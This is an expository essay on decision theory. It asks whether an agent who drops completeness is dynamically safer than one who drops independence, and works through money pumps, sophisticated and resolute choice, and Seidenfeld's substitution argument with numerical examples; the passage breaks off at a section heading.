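# Is it dynamically safer for an agent to drop completeness than to drop the independence axiom?

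## Completeness, independence and what dynamic safety means

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent by a utility function, which measures how much she values each outcome, and a probability function over the ways the world might be. She ranks options by their expected utility, which is the average of their possible utilities weighted by probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent ranks lotteries this way if her preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. So anyone who thinks a rational agent may depart from the theory has to name an axiom she may break. The usual candidates are completeness, which requires that she can compare any two options, and independence, which requires that her preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option at the same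 odds.

A sequence of choices can leave an agent worse off, by her own standards, than she needed to be, even if each choice seems sensible. This risk doesn't arise when she makes only one choice, so either axiom can look dispensable in that case. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that agents who give up independence face this risk, and that agents who give up completeness can escape it. Defenders of dropping independence disagreed with him, as did defenders of keeping both axioms, and much of the disagreement depends on how terms are defined.

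### The axioms

Let X ≽ Y mean that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. She prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not; she is indifferent when both hold. Write αX + (1 − α)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability α and Z otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the three axioms that matter here in roughly this form:

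- Completeness: for all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Someone who prefers neither an apple nor an orange, and does not find them equally good either, violates it.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to Oslo must prefer Rome to Oslo.
- Independence: for all X, Y and Z, and every α above 0 and up to 1, X ≽ Y if and only if αX + (1 − α)Z ≽ αY + (1 − α)Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.

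(There is a fourth, continuity, which rules out infinitely strong preferences. It plays little part in this dispute.)

Independence comes in several strengths. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all of expected utility theory, distinguishes the two-way version above from a much weaker one. Under the weak version, if the agent prefers X to Y, then mixing both with Z at the same probability never makes her prefer the mixture containing Y. Mixing can therefore remove her preference but not reverse it.

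### Gaps and indifference

An agent without completeness has a preferential gap between some pair of options: she prefers neither, and she is not indifferent. She might pick either option whether she has a gap or is indifferent, but we can tell the two apart by making one option slightly better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who has no preference between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. If Kay were indifferent, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday. It doesn't, although she prefers seven days to six, so she has a preferential gap.

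Gustafsson runs the test in the other direction, using a souring, which is a version of an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If she is indifferent between two options, any souring of one makes her prefer the other, whereas a gap persists under at least some sourings. He argues that the distinction needs a test of this sort because otherwise we could relabel all the indifferences of an agent who satisfies expected utility theory as gaps, without changing her conduct or making her easier to exploit. He treats the claim that a gap persists under some sourings as a stipulation about what "gap" means. He then adds a substantive assumption, which his case against incomplete preferences needs, that a gap which persists under sourings of one option also persists under sourings of the other.

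Economists have sometimes doubted that completeness can be tested. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, grants that someone who picks X over Y will either accept or refuse a small bribe to switch, so preferences have no gaps if they are defined as choices. But he rejects that definition. He treats a preference as a goal that explains some of what a person does, and holds that the choices it doesn't explain may be erratic without making her irrational.

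If we call the gap indifference, Kay's preferences are complete but not transitive. She is indifferent between painting and six days at the beach, and between painting and seven days, yet she prefers seven days to six. Seidenfeld says such agents give up "ordering", which covers both completeness and transitivity, so his argument does not depend on whether we call the gap indifference.

### Giving up completeness

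Suppose an agent knows only that the probability of an event R lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Bet X yields 1 if R happens and 0 otherwise. Bet Y yields 1 if R does not happen and 0 otherwise. Option S yields 0.40 for certain. These payoffs are in units of utility, so her attitude to money doesn't matter. On a probability model that assigns R probability p, the expected utility is p for X, 1 − p for Y, and 0.40 for S.

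Bewley's agent keeps the whole set of models and prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility on every one of them. These unanimity preferences don't rank any pair of the options here. X beats S on models where p is above 0.40 and loses to it where p is below 0.40. Y beats S where p is low and loses to it where p is high, and X beats Y only where p exceeds 0.50. Even with a charge of just under 0.50 for taking X, she would not prefer Y, because X would still have the higher expected utility at p = 0.75.

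What do such preferences keep? Hill (2016) notes that Bewley's model retains every standard axiom except completeness, independence included. The proof takes two lines. On any single model p,

EUₚ(αX + (1 − α)Z) − EUₚ(αY + (1 − α)Z) = α × [EUₚ(X) − EUₚ(Y)].

Since α is positive, the left side is positive on every model exactly when the bracket on the right is. Each model's expected utility satisfies independence, so a preference relation that requires all the models to agree satisfies it too. The relation is also transitive, because if X beats Y on every model and Y beats Z on every model, then X beats Z on every model.

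Unanimity preferences do not settle what to do when no option beats all the others, so the agent also needs a choice rule. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative is better on every model. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is stricter and permits an option only if it maximises expected utility on at least one model (ties allowed). In the running example, when the choice is among X, Y and S, maximality permits S because neither bet beats it on every model. E-admissibility forbids S because on every model one of the two bets is worth at least 0.50, which is more than S is worth.

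Bewley wanted such agents for economic reasons. People often disagree about the future but seldom bet on it, which is odd if each person has a single probability for every event. Two agents with sets of probabilities will bet with each other on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it is higher than the highest probability the other gives it.

### Giving up independence

A second family of theories takes the same uncertainty and turns it into a complete ranking. Maxmin expected utility, also called Gamma-maximin, scores each option f by its worst case over the set of models:

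V(f) = the minimum, over all models p in the set, of EUₚ(f).

Every option gets a number, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. In the example, she prefers S to either bet and is indifferent between the bets. This is true indifference, because a charge of 0.01 on X is enough to make her prefer Y.

| Option | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.25 | 0.75 |
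| Y | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| S | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fair coin: X or Y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fair coin: S or Y | 0.325 | 0.575 |

The agent violates independence. She prefers S to X, but her preference reverses when each is mixed with Y by a fair coin toss. In the last two rows of the table, the mixture of X and Y scores 0.50 and the mixture of S and Y only 0.325. This reversal violates even Gustafsson's weak version of the axiom. It occurs because the model that is worst for X is best for Y, so the two bets hedge each other, and the minimum reflects this only if it is taken after mixing. The unanimity agent has a gap between S and X and still has one between the mixtures, as the two-line proof requires.

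The best-known case for preferences like these is Daniel Ellsberg's. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. The agent chooses between f₁ and f₂, and then between f₃ and f₄. Each option pays $100 if the ball drawn is one of the colours shown for it.

| Bet | Wins on | Lowest expected utility, with u($100) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | red | 1/3 |
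| f₂ | black | 0 |
| f₃ | red or yellow | 1/3 |
| f₄ | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer f₁ to f₂ and f₄ to f₃. Within each pair, both bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, and the two pairs differ only in what that amount is. So no single probability function can produce both preferences. Maxmin expected utility produces both, as the right-hand column shows.

In the other famous case, from Maurice Allais, all the probabilities are known. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, sets out Allais's choices in present-day money, with a fair draw from 100 tickets.

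| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €250 million | €1.25 billion | €0 |
| B | €250 million | €250 million | €250 million |
| C | €0 | €1.25 billion | €0 |
| D | €0 | €250 million | €0 + €250 million |

People often prefer B to A because B is certain, and C to D because neither is certain and C offers the bigger prize with only one fewer winning ticket. But the first 89 tickets pay the same within each pair, so under expected utility theory each choice should depend only on the other eleven. On those eleven tickets, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D, so someone who follows the theory must choose either B and D or A and C.

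 Lottery D pays its €250 million on all eleven of them, lottery C its €1.25 billion on ten.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility makes room for the Allais choices. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out, expected utility theory credits an agent with only two inner attitudes, her credences (degrees of belief) and her utilities. Buchak adds a third, an attitude to risk, in the form of a function r that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. List the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as outcome i. Then

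RU(f) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that. She then adds the utility gained from each possible improvement, weighted by r(P), where P is her probability of doing at least that well. If r(P) = P, this is expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(P) = P². If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, she values B at 1 and A at 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so she chooses B. She values C at 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and D at 0.0121, so she chooses C. These are the Allais choices, and the ranking that produces them is complete and transitive.

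Dropping completeness and dropping independence are not rival explanations of the same behaviour. Where the probabilities are known, Bewley's agent maximises expected utility, so she cannot have the Allais preferences. In Ellsberg's case, she cannot compare the two options in either pair, so she is permitted to choose f₁ and f₄ without preferring them.

### Choosing in sequence

Decision theorists draw a sequence of choices as a tree. Squares mark choice nodes, where the agent decides, and circles mark chance nodes, where the next branch depends on a chance event such as a coin toss or the weather. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node that the agent can reach by following it. Most of the arguments also assume separability, the principle that what it is rational to do at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on the branches she has already passed.

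Separability is similar to independence. Independence requires an agent to ignore cases where two options have the same outcome, and separability requires her to ignore parts of the decision tree she can no longer reach. Once a chance node has resolved, the cases she had to ignore under independence have become branches she can no longer reach, so an axiom about single choices has consequences for sequences of choices.

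A single decision tree can distinguish the four styles of choice that matter here. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker with cyclic preferences. She prefers one lump of sugar to two and two to three, because she can't taste those differences and wants to limit her sugar. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three. Neither of the departures above allows such a cycle, so she is a neutral test case. She starts with one lump. A trader offers her three lumps for the one, then two for the three, and finally one for the two plus a small fee that she would be willing to pay. If she declines any offer, the trading stops.

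A myopic agent treats each offer as the only choice she will ever make. She accepts all three and ends with the cup she started with, having paid the fee. A naive agent considers the plans available to her and starts on one whose result she finds acceptable, without checking whether she will stick to it. She may plan to end with two lumps, reach them, and then accept the last trade anyway.

A sophisticated agent works backwards. She predicts that she would accept the final offer, so the second trade would leave her with one lump, minus the fee, which she likes less than three lumps. So she will accept the first trade, decline the second, and finish with three lumps and all her money. This foresight doesn't always protect her, because Gustafsson gives another decision tree, with the fee up front, in which the sophisticated agent pays at once.

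A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out even if, at a later node, she would prefer to abandon it. If she has settled on two lumps, she refuses the last trade although she would now rather make it. She thereby rejects separability, because her reason for refusing comes from her earlier plan.

### Senses of dynamic safety

Whether an agent is dynamically safe depends on what counts as harm. The clearest case is a sure loss, where the agent ends up with a souring (a worse version) of something she could have had. Gustafsson counts a sure loss against her only if she could have kept the better thing by turning down every offer, because even agents with impeccable preferences can miss a better plan in some cases with infinitely many trades. Bewley uses a broader notion, dominance, where one plan dominates another if its expected reward is higher on every model. The fair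 coin between X and Y dominates S in this sense, since its expected reward is 0.50 and that of S is 0.40. But the coin may leave her with nothing, while S always pays 0.40, so an agent who takes S has not suffered a sure loss. Arguments about dominated plans can use either notion, and it is easier to fault an agent under the broader one.

The weakest kind of safety is that the agent's preferences never require her to take a dominated plan. A decision tree in which they do require this is a forcing money pump. Gustafsson holds that a single possible tree of this kind is enough to show that the preferences are irrational, however unlikely anyone is to face it, because rationality should not depend on luck. Someone more concerned with how much an agent will lose in practice would want to know how often such trees occur.

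A stronger kind of safety is that her preferences never permit a dominated plan. *Dynamic Choice* borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome in which an agent's preferences do permit one. God tells Abraham to sacrifice Isaac, and Abraham has a gap between obeying and saving his son, so he may permissibly set out for the mountain. At the foot of it he still has the gap, so he may permissibly turn back. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, and turning back is definitely worse than never having set out. Nothing compelled him to end up there, but his preferences allowed both steps. An agent can therefore be safe in the first sense but not in this one, and non-forcing money pumps exploit that difference.

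Another kind of dynamic safety is keeping to one's plans. Suppose the maxmin agent plans to toss the fair coin and hold whichever bet it gives her, a plan she values at 0.50. The coin lands heads, so she holds X, with R still undecided. If she is then offered S, she swaps, because she values S at 0.40 and X at only 0.25. Had the coin landed tails, she would have swapped Y for S in the same way. The unanimity agent has a preference gap between X and S at that point, so her preferences allow her either to keep to the plan or to abandon it. But keeping to one's plans is a poor guide to the other kinds of safety. A sophisticated agent almost never breaks a plan, because she adopts only plans she expects to carry out, and she may have dismissed a better plan because she did not expect to keep to it.

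The last kind concerns information. Suppose the agent can learn some fact for free before she chooses, and can still act as she would have without it. An expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid learning the fact. An agent who does pay takes a loss, though no trader profits from it, and she may do so even if she carries out every plan she makes.

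## How an agent without independence is made to pay

The same cautious risk-weighted agent, with r(p) = p², now faces the usual prizes in Allais's problem. Her utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, so she prefers a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She loses no money if this is her only choice. But if the lottery comes in two stages, with a decision in between, she will pay a fee for a sure $1 million that she could have had for free.

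### The fee-paying tree

At node 1 the agent can take $1 million minus a small fee, which has a utility of 0.995, or she can go on. If she goes on, she has a 0.89 chance of receiving $1 million straight away. Otherwise she reaches node 2, where she chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The numbers are constructed for illustration. She has three plans:

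| Plan | What it yields | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | $1 million minus the fee | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Go on, take $1 million at node 2 | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Go on, gamble at node 2 | $5 million (10%), $1 million (89%), nothing (1%) | 0.9901 | 1.09 |

A sophisticated agent reasons backward from the last choice. At node 2 the gamble is worth r(10/11) × 2 = (100/121) × 2, or about 1.65, and $1 million is worth 1, so she would gamble. Going on therefore gives her the lottery in the bottom row, which is worth 0.9901. The fee option is worth 0.995, so she pays the fee. This is a sure loss, because going on and taking $1 million at node 2 would have given her the full $1 million however the chances fell.

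Her attitude to risk is the same at both nodes, but squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. At node 1, the gamble adds a 10% chance of the bigger prize, which squaring reduces to 0.01, but it also removes a certainty, which lowers the gamble's value to her by about 0.02. At node 2, the chance of the bigger prize is 10/11, which squaring reduces only to 0.83.

### What the argument assumes

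The calculation relies on four premises, and she keeps her money if we deny the right one.

One assumption is the reduction of compound lotteries, which says that only the overall probabilities of the final outcomes matter, not the stages by which they arise. Suppose she instead replaces node 2 with its value to her, 1.65, before evaluating the rest. Going on then offers her at least 1, with a 0.11 chance of 0.65 more, so it is worth 1 + r(0.11) × 0.65, or about 1.008, and she goes on without paying the fee. The economist Uzi Segal argued for giving up reduction. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, finds no normative fault in this approach but warns that it makes probabilities in decision trees awkward to handle. The approach also makes her evaluations depend on the order of events. If the draw that settles the gamble came before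 the draw that decides whether she needs it, the same method would value the plan of going on and gambling at about 0.974, and she would rather pay the fee than commit to that plan.

Separability is the premise that she ignores the branches she has already passed. Suppose she reaches node 2 and still takes account of the 0.89 chance of $1 million that she just missed. She then compares the two plans as wholes, 0.9901 against 1, and takes the $1 million. Since she can foresee this at node 1, she goes on and pays no fee. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen both defended agents of this kind, McClennen under the name of resolute choice. Sarin and Wakker (1994) point out in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* that such an agent cannot work out what to do in one part of a tree without looking at the rest.

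Agents who do not use sophisticated choice avoid the fee, but they gamble if they reach node 2. A myopic agent regards the $1 million as already hers, so she sees no reason to pay for it. A naive agent adopts the plan worth 1 but abandons it at node 2, and so follows the plan she ranked last. Neither suffers a sure loss, because the gamble might pay $5 million. But a small change to the tree exposes both to a sure loss. Suppose the agent starts with the lottery in the bottom row and can swap it for a sure $1 million for a fee of 0.005. She accepts, since 0.995 is more than 0.9901. If the draw then goes against the 0.89 chance, she can pay another 0.005 to swap her $1 million for the gamble, and she does. She ends up with the lottery she started with, minus one or two fees depending on the draw. A sophisticated agent foresees this and declines the first offer.

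Etchart-Vincent calls sophisticated choice a second-best procedure, and the decision tree with the fee shows why. The agent follows her plan, but she couldn't choose the plan she most preferred.

The remaining premise is that her preferences stay the same throughout. Etchart-Vincent retells the economist Peter Hammond's example of a potential addict who would most like to drink for a while and then stop, but knows he won't be able to stop once he starts. He does best to refuse the first glass. An expected utility maximiser in his position might pay someone to lock up the bottles, and that payment would have nothing to do with independence. So the fee counts against the risk-weighted agent only because her utilities and her attitude to risk don't change. If she could change them so that she preferred the $1 million at node 2, she would be safe. But *Money-Pump Arguments* counts this escape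 against her original preferences, since she had to give them up to avoid the loss.

### Agents who keep independence

An expected utility maximiser faces no reversal in this tree, whatever her utilities. For her,

EU(go on and gamble) − EU(go on and take $1 million) = 0.11 × [EU(gamble) − u($1 million)].

The sign of the left side determines which plan she prefers at node 1, and the sign of the bracket determines what she does at node 2. Since 0.11 is positive, the signs are always the same, so she follows the plan she preferred. With the utilities above, she wants to gamble at both nodes. If she valued $5 million at less than 1.1, she would want the sure $1 million at both. Either way, going on is worth at least 1 to her, so she never pays.

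An agent with unanimity preferences behaves the same way here, because all the probabilities are known. To give her a preferential gap, suppose she knows only that the chance of $5 million at node 2 lies between 0.40 and 0.95. At node 2 the gamble is then worth between 0.80 and 1.90 and the alternative is worth 1, so she has a gap. At node 1 the plan to go on and gamble is worth between 0.978 and 1.099 and the plan to take $1 million is worth 1, so she has a gap there too. Because the equation holds on every model in her set, a preference at one node can't become the opposite preference at the other. If she expects to gamble at node 2, she also has a gap between going on and paying the fee, so her preferences allow her to pay but don't require it.

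### Gustafsson's money pumps

The fee-paying tree is a special case of a money pump that Gustafsson uses against anyone who violates even the weak version of independence. Such an agent prefers some A to some B, yet prefers a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise to the same lottery with A in place of B. In the tree above, A is the gamble, B and C are both $1 million, and p is 0.11.

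The agent starts with the lottery over B and C. An exploiter offers to let her keep it for a small fee, with no further trades. If she refuses and the chance event gives her B, he offers to swap it for A. She knows she would accept, so refusing in effect gives her the lottery over A and C. She would rather pay the fee and keep her original lottery, so she pays, although she could have kept it for free by refusing both offers.

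The maxmin agent falls into the same trap with the earlier bets X and Y, for and against R, and the option S, which pays 0.40 for certain. She holds a ticket that gives her X if a fair coin lands heads and Y if it lands tails, which she values at 0.50. Before the toss, the exploiter asks her for 0.01 and says that if she refuses, he will offer to swap her X for S if the coin lands heads. She would accept that swap, as before, so refusing leaves her with S on heads and Y on tails, which she values at only 0.325. So she pays the 0.01, and would have paid anything below 0.175.

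If an agent with unanimity preferences holds the same ticket, her preferences do not require her to pay the fee. After heads she may keep X, and refusing the fee and keeping X is worth 0.50 on every model, compared with the 0.49 she would have after paying. If she expects to swap, refusing gives her a lottery over S and Y worth between 0.325 and 0.575, depending on the model, so paying is not better on all of them.

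Gustafsson's argument has fewer premises than many earlier ones. He assumes separability, backward induction, and that someone who prefers one thing to another would give up some small amount to get it. Reduction is built into his definition of a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. This pump avoids a common worry about backward induction, which is that an agent who has already made a mistake may have no reason to trust her later choices. It avoids the worry because paying the fee ends the tree. If going on were rational, she would reach node 2 with her rationality intact and would choose A. Since she can foresee this, going on would not have been rational after all.

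Gustafsson needs more assumptions to defend the stronger version of independence that expected utility theory requires. Mixing may remove a preference without reversing it, so that the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between the lotteries containing them. Gustafsson then makes A slightly worse, but not so much that she stops preferring it to B. She now prefers the lottery containing B to the one containing the worsened A, which gives him the reversal he needs. This step assumes transitivity and that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse. It also assumes completeness, to rule out a preferential gap between the two original lotteries. So an opponent who rejects completeness can accept his pump against reversals without accepting his case for the full axiom.

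There is another gap to close. The fee-paying tree exploits an agent who would gamble at node 2, and someone might have the Allais preferences and still want the sure $1 million there. Gustafsson therefore gives a pump that uses only the two Allais preferences. Let a fair coin decide which of two lotteries the agent will hold:

- on heads, an 11% chance of $1 million;
- on tails, a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million.

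After heads she would pay a little to swap her lottery for a 10% chance of $5 million, and after tails she would pay a little to swap it for a sure $1 million. With or without these swaps, her overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, so she would only lose the fee. Because she foresees this, she pays a smaller fee at the start to prevent the trading. This money pump also assumes that she prefers given chances without a fee to the same chances with one, which no defender of the Allais preferences would want to deny. The same construction works against the Ellsberg preferences.

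### Folding back a tree

Economists reached a similar conclusion when they asked how to evaluate decision trees. In the standard method, called folding back or rolling back, the analyst works from the end of the tree to the start, replacing each later node with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent regards as equally good. LaValle and Wapman argued in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* (1986) that this method is legitimate only for agents who satisfy independence. Gordon Hazen replied in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?* (1987) that most such analyses are proper without the axiom, and that the error lies in converting the tree into a single choice among complete plans. In the fee-paying tree, the risk-weighted agent's value for going on depends on which approach she takes. It is 1.008 when she folds back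 and ignores reduction, but 0.9901 when she treats going on and gambling as one lottery.

Sarin and Wakker showed that a weaker assumption is enough to bring independence back. Suppose an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the day is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the decision tree with either the weather or the crowd first, and it seems that the order shouldn't matter. To fold back the weather-first tree, the vendor has to evaluate the warm cases separately from the cold ones. To fold back the crowd-first tree, he has to evaluate the big-crowd cases separately from the small-crowd ones. If the order makes no difference, his preferences must meet both requirements, and by a theorem of W. M. Gorman he must then be able to evaluate every combination of cases separately from the others, which is independence. The proof requires no known probabilities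 and no rule for multiplying them. It assumes that his preferences are complete and transitive, so it applies to agents who drop only independence.

To keep folding back without independence, an agent therefore has to let the order of events matter. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker 1998) adds the condition that an agent who uses one family of theories within a tree should use the same family when she evaluates whole plans in a single step. Under this condition, rank-dependent theories, the family that includes Buchak's, can depart from expected utility only at the last stage, while theories in which any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either can depart from it only at the first.

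The risk-weighted agent would avoid the fee under the first of these exceptions. She squares probabilities at node 2 and takes ordinary expectations at node 1, so going on is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.65, or about 1.07, and she goes on and gambles. But at node 1 she now prefers gambling to a sure $1 million, so within this tree she no longer has the Allais preference that her theory was meant to accommodate.

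Maxmin expected utility does better because it can depart from expected utility at every stage, provided the set of models contains every combination of the probabilities that the agent considers possible at the separate nodes. For the ticket for X or Y, this means adding models on which R has probability 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails. Both bets do badly on such a model, so the ticket is now worth 0.25 rather than 0.50, while the lottery over S and Y is still worth 0.325. The agent refuses to pay the exploiter's fee and swaps X for S if the coin lands heads, as she planned.

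She is safe because she gives up the hedge between X and Y. She originally thought the coin had nothing to do with R, but she now has to allow for models in which it does. The order of events also matters. If R is settled before the toss, the ticket gives her an even chance of 1 however R turned out, so she values it at 0.50 again.

### Briggs and Buchak

In *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), Rachael Briggs raises two objections to Buchak's theory, one about simplifying decisions and one about choosing over time. Briggs's example agent, Rhoda, has the same risk function as the agent above.

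The first objection concerns a purchase of frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. An expected utility maximiser can combine all the cursed cases into a single value and then ignore the details. Briggs argues that Rhoda cannot, because how much a group of cases contributes depends on what happens in the others. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that Rhoda can still evaluate a group separately if no case outside it falls strictly between its best and worst cases. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so she can evaluate those two groups separately, but she can't do the same for yogurts with and without toppings. The gamble at node 2 of the fee-paying tree fails Buchak's test because it leads to nothing or to $5 million, and the $1 million on the other branch lies in between. If the other branch paid nothing, the gamble would pass, and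 Rhoda would prefer it both in advance and on reaching node 2.

The objection about time uses a bonus instead of a fee. Rhoda prefers a sure $1 million to the Allais lottery. Someone offers her a small bonus if she agrees to learn, before choosing, which of two events has occurred. She foresees that if she learns that one of them occurred, she will choose the lottery. Since she prefers $1 million without the bonus to the lottery with it, she turns down the offer. But if she had accepted and chosen the $1 million anyway, she would have had both the $1 million and the bonus. Briggs concludes that sophisticated Rhoda chooses a dominated strategy.

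Buchak agrees that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational if the better one is available, and that naive Rhoda is irrational for this reason. But she denies that the better strategy is available to sophisticated Rhoda, because Rhoda can never choose all of it at once. Briggs answers that it is enough that Rhoda can perform each step when its time comes. According to Buchak, that answer doesn't fit with sophisticated choice, which tells an agent to treat her later choices as fixed, much as she would treat another person's. If Rhoda is a series of selves who treat later choices this way, her case resembles a game in which two players each respond sensibly to the other and end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached, though on the standard view neither has been irrational. If Rhoda is instead a single agent who acts over time, Buchak thinks Rhoda should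 choose resolutely, and then Rhoda collects the bonus.

One weakness of the comparison with two players is that people usually end up with such results because they want different things, whereas Rhoda's earlier and later selves have the same utilities and the same attitude to risk. Two expected utility maximisers who shared their utilities and initial beliefs would not lose the bonus, even if one learned the answer before choosing. Gustafsson also replies to the point about availability, in a discussion of cyclic preferences that applies equally here. He accepts that the agent's first choice may be sensible, given what she will do later, but criticises the preferences that put the better plan out of her reach.

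Buchak accepts that the agent suffers a loss over time and calls this unfortunate, but she denies that any of Rhoda's selves has acted irrationally. She also concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated strategy must reject risk-weighted utility. But she thinks these two commitments don't belong together, and that resolute choice may be the better option for anyone who thinks a person's successive selves are more closely united than separate people are.

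## Seidenfeld's argument that giving up independence is what causes incoherence

Buchak defended the sophisticated agent by arguing that the better plan was never available to her. Seidenfeld's argument doesn't depend on the agent suffering a loss, so it applies even if that defence succeeds. He claims that an agent who gives up independence contradicts her own judgements about which options are equally good, while an agent who gives up ordering and follows Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, does not.

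Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, opposed the many authors, including Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, who had relaxed independence to accommodate the Allais and Ellsberg choices. *Economics and Philosophy* published two comments on his paper that year. According to the *Editors' Note*, McClennen supported giving up independence rather than ordering, while Peter Hammond opposed any weakening of expected utility theory. The editors also describe Seidenfeld's defence of giving up ordering as a claim about one specific proposal, Levi's, so the defence does not cover other rules such as maximality.

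### The substitution test

Seidenfeld assumes that the agent he criticises is sophisticated, that her values stay the same throughout, and that her choices are based on a complete and transitive ranking. An option is admissible if her choice rule permits it. She is sequentially coherent if replacing an option at a terminal choice node (the last choice on its branch) with another she likes exactly as much never changes which options are admissible earlier in the tree. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, calls this condition dynamic substitution.

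The maxmin agent violates independence with the bets X and Y, for and against R, and the option S, which pays 0.40 for certain. At node 1 she can take S or go on. If she goes on, a fair coin decides whether she is offered X or Y, and she can accept the bet or leave with nothing. She would accept either bet, so going on amounts to a coin flip between X and Y. She values that at 0.50, which is more than the 0.40 from S, so she goes on.

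Now a sure payment of 0.25 replaces each bet. She is indifferent between the payment and the bet, and would accept either. But if she goes on, she now gets 0.25 whatever happens, so she takes S.

| Offer on heads | Offer on tails | Value of going on | Choice at node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 0.50 | Go on |
| Sure 0.25 | Y | 0.25 | Take S |
| Sure 0.25 | Sure 0.25 | 0.25 | Take S |

The middle row shows that a single swap is enough. Without X, nothing hedges Y, and the ticket loses half its value even though she rated X no higher than the payment that replaced it.

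The risk-weighted agent fails in the other direction. In the fee-paying tree, she paid because she would have gambled at node 2. If we replace that gamble with a sure sum that she values equally, continuing is worth 1.008 to her, more than the 0.995 she has after paying, so she no longer pays.

An expected utility maximiser who reasons backwards in the same way passes the test. Her value for a plan is a weighted sum of her values for its parts, so replacing one part with another of equal value doesn't change the sum. Seidenfeld therefore blames the failure on giving up independence rather than on backward induction.

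Seidenfeld's conclusion covers all agents who keep ordering and drop independence. They can violate independence in two ways. In the starker case, the agent prefers S to each of two options but prefers a mixture of the two to S, as the maxmin agent does with X and Y. Some theories without independence rule this out because they always rank a mixture somewhere between its components. For agents who follow those theories, Seidenfeld needs a subtler violation, in which the agent is indifferent between two options but not between the lotteries formed by mixing each with the same third option.

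Every violation of independence leads to a violation of this subtler kind, given two modest assumptions about money. The first is that for every option there is a sure sum that the agent likes exactly as much. The second is that she always likes a lottery more when one of its prizes becomes a larger sum. Suppose that replacing an option with its equivalent sum never changed the value of a lottery that contained it. We could then compare a lottery over F and H with a lottery over G and H at the same odds by replacing F and G with their equivalent sums and seeing which sum was larger. The lottery containing F would rank higher exactly when F ranked above G, as independence requires. So if she violates independence, replacing some option with its equivalent sum must change the value of some lottery. Because her ranking is complete, she prefers either the original lottery or the altered one,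 and we can pick a sure sum that she ranks between them. If we let her choose at node 1 between taking that sum and going on to the lottery, the replacement changes her choice.

Rabinowicz gives a tree, adapted from Seidenfeld's, in which the agent also comes to regret her choice. This agent prefers a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Event E has probability 0.11. If she goes up at the first node and E occurs, she chooses between $1 million and the gamble. If she goes down, she pays a small fee, and if E occurs she chooses between the gamble and nothing. On both paths she wins nothing if E doesn't occur.

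She knows that after going up she would take the $1 million, which gives her an 11% chance of it overall. After going down she would gamble, which gives her a 10% chance of $5 million. She prefers the chance of $5 million even with the fee, so she goes down. She is then bound to wish at some point that she had gone up. If E doesn't occur, she has paid the fee for nothing. If E does occur, the gamble minus the fee is worse than either option she would have had after going up. McClennen answered that her regret need not last, since the gamble may pay $5 million and she would never have won that by going up.

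This answer doesn't help with substitution. Rabinowicz supposes that she is indifferent between the gamble and a sure sum of perhaps $600,000 or $700,000. If that sum replaces the gamble on the lower path, going down gives her an 11% chance of that sum, minus the fee, and going up gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. So she now goes up, although the only change was to replace the gamble with a sum she considered just as good.

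### Why Levi's rule passes

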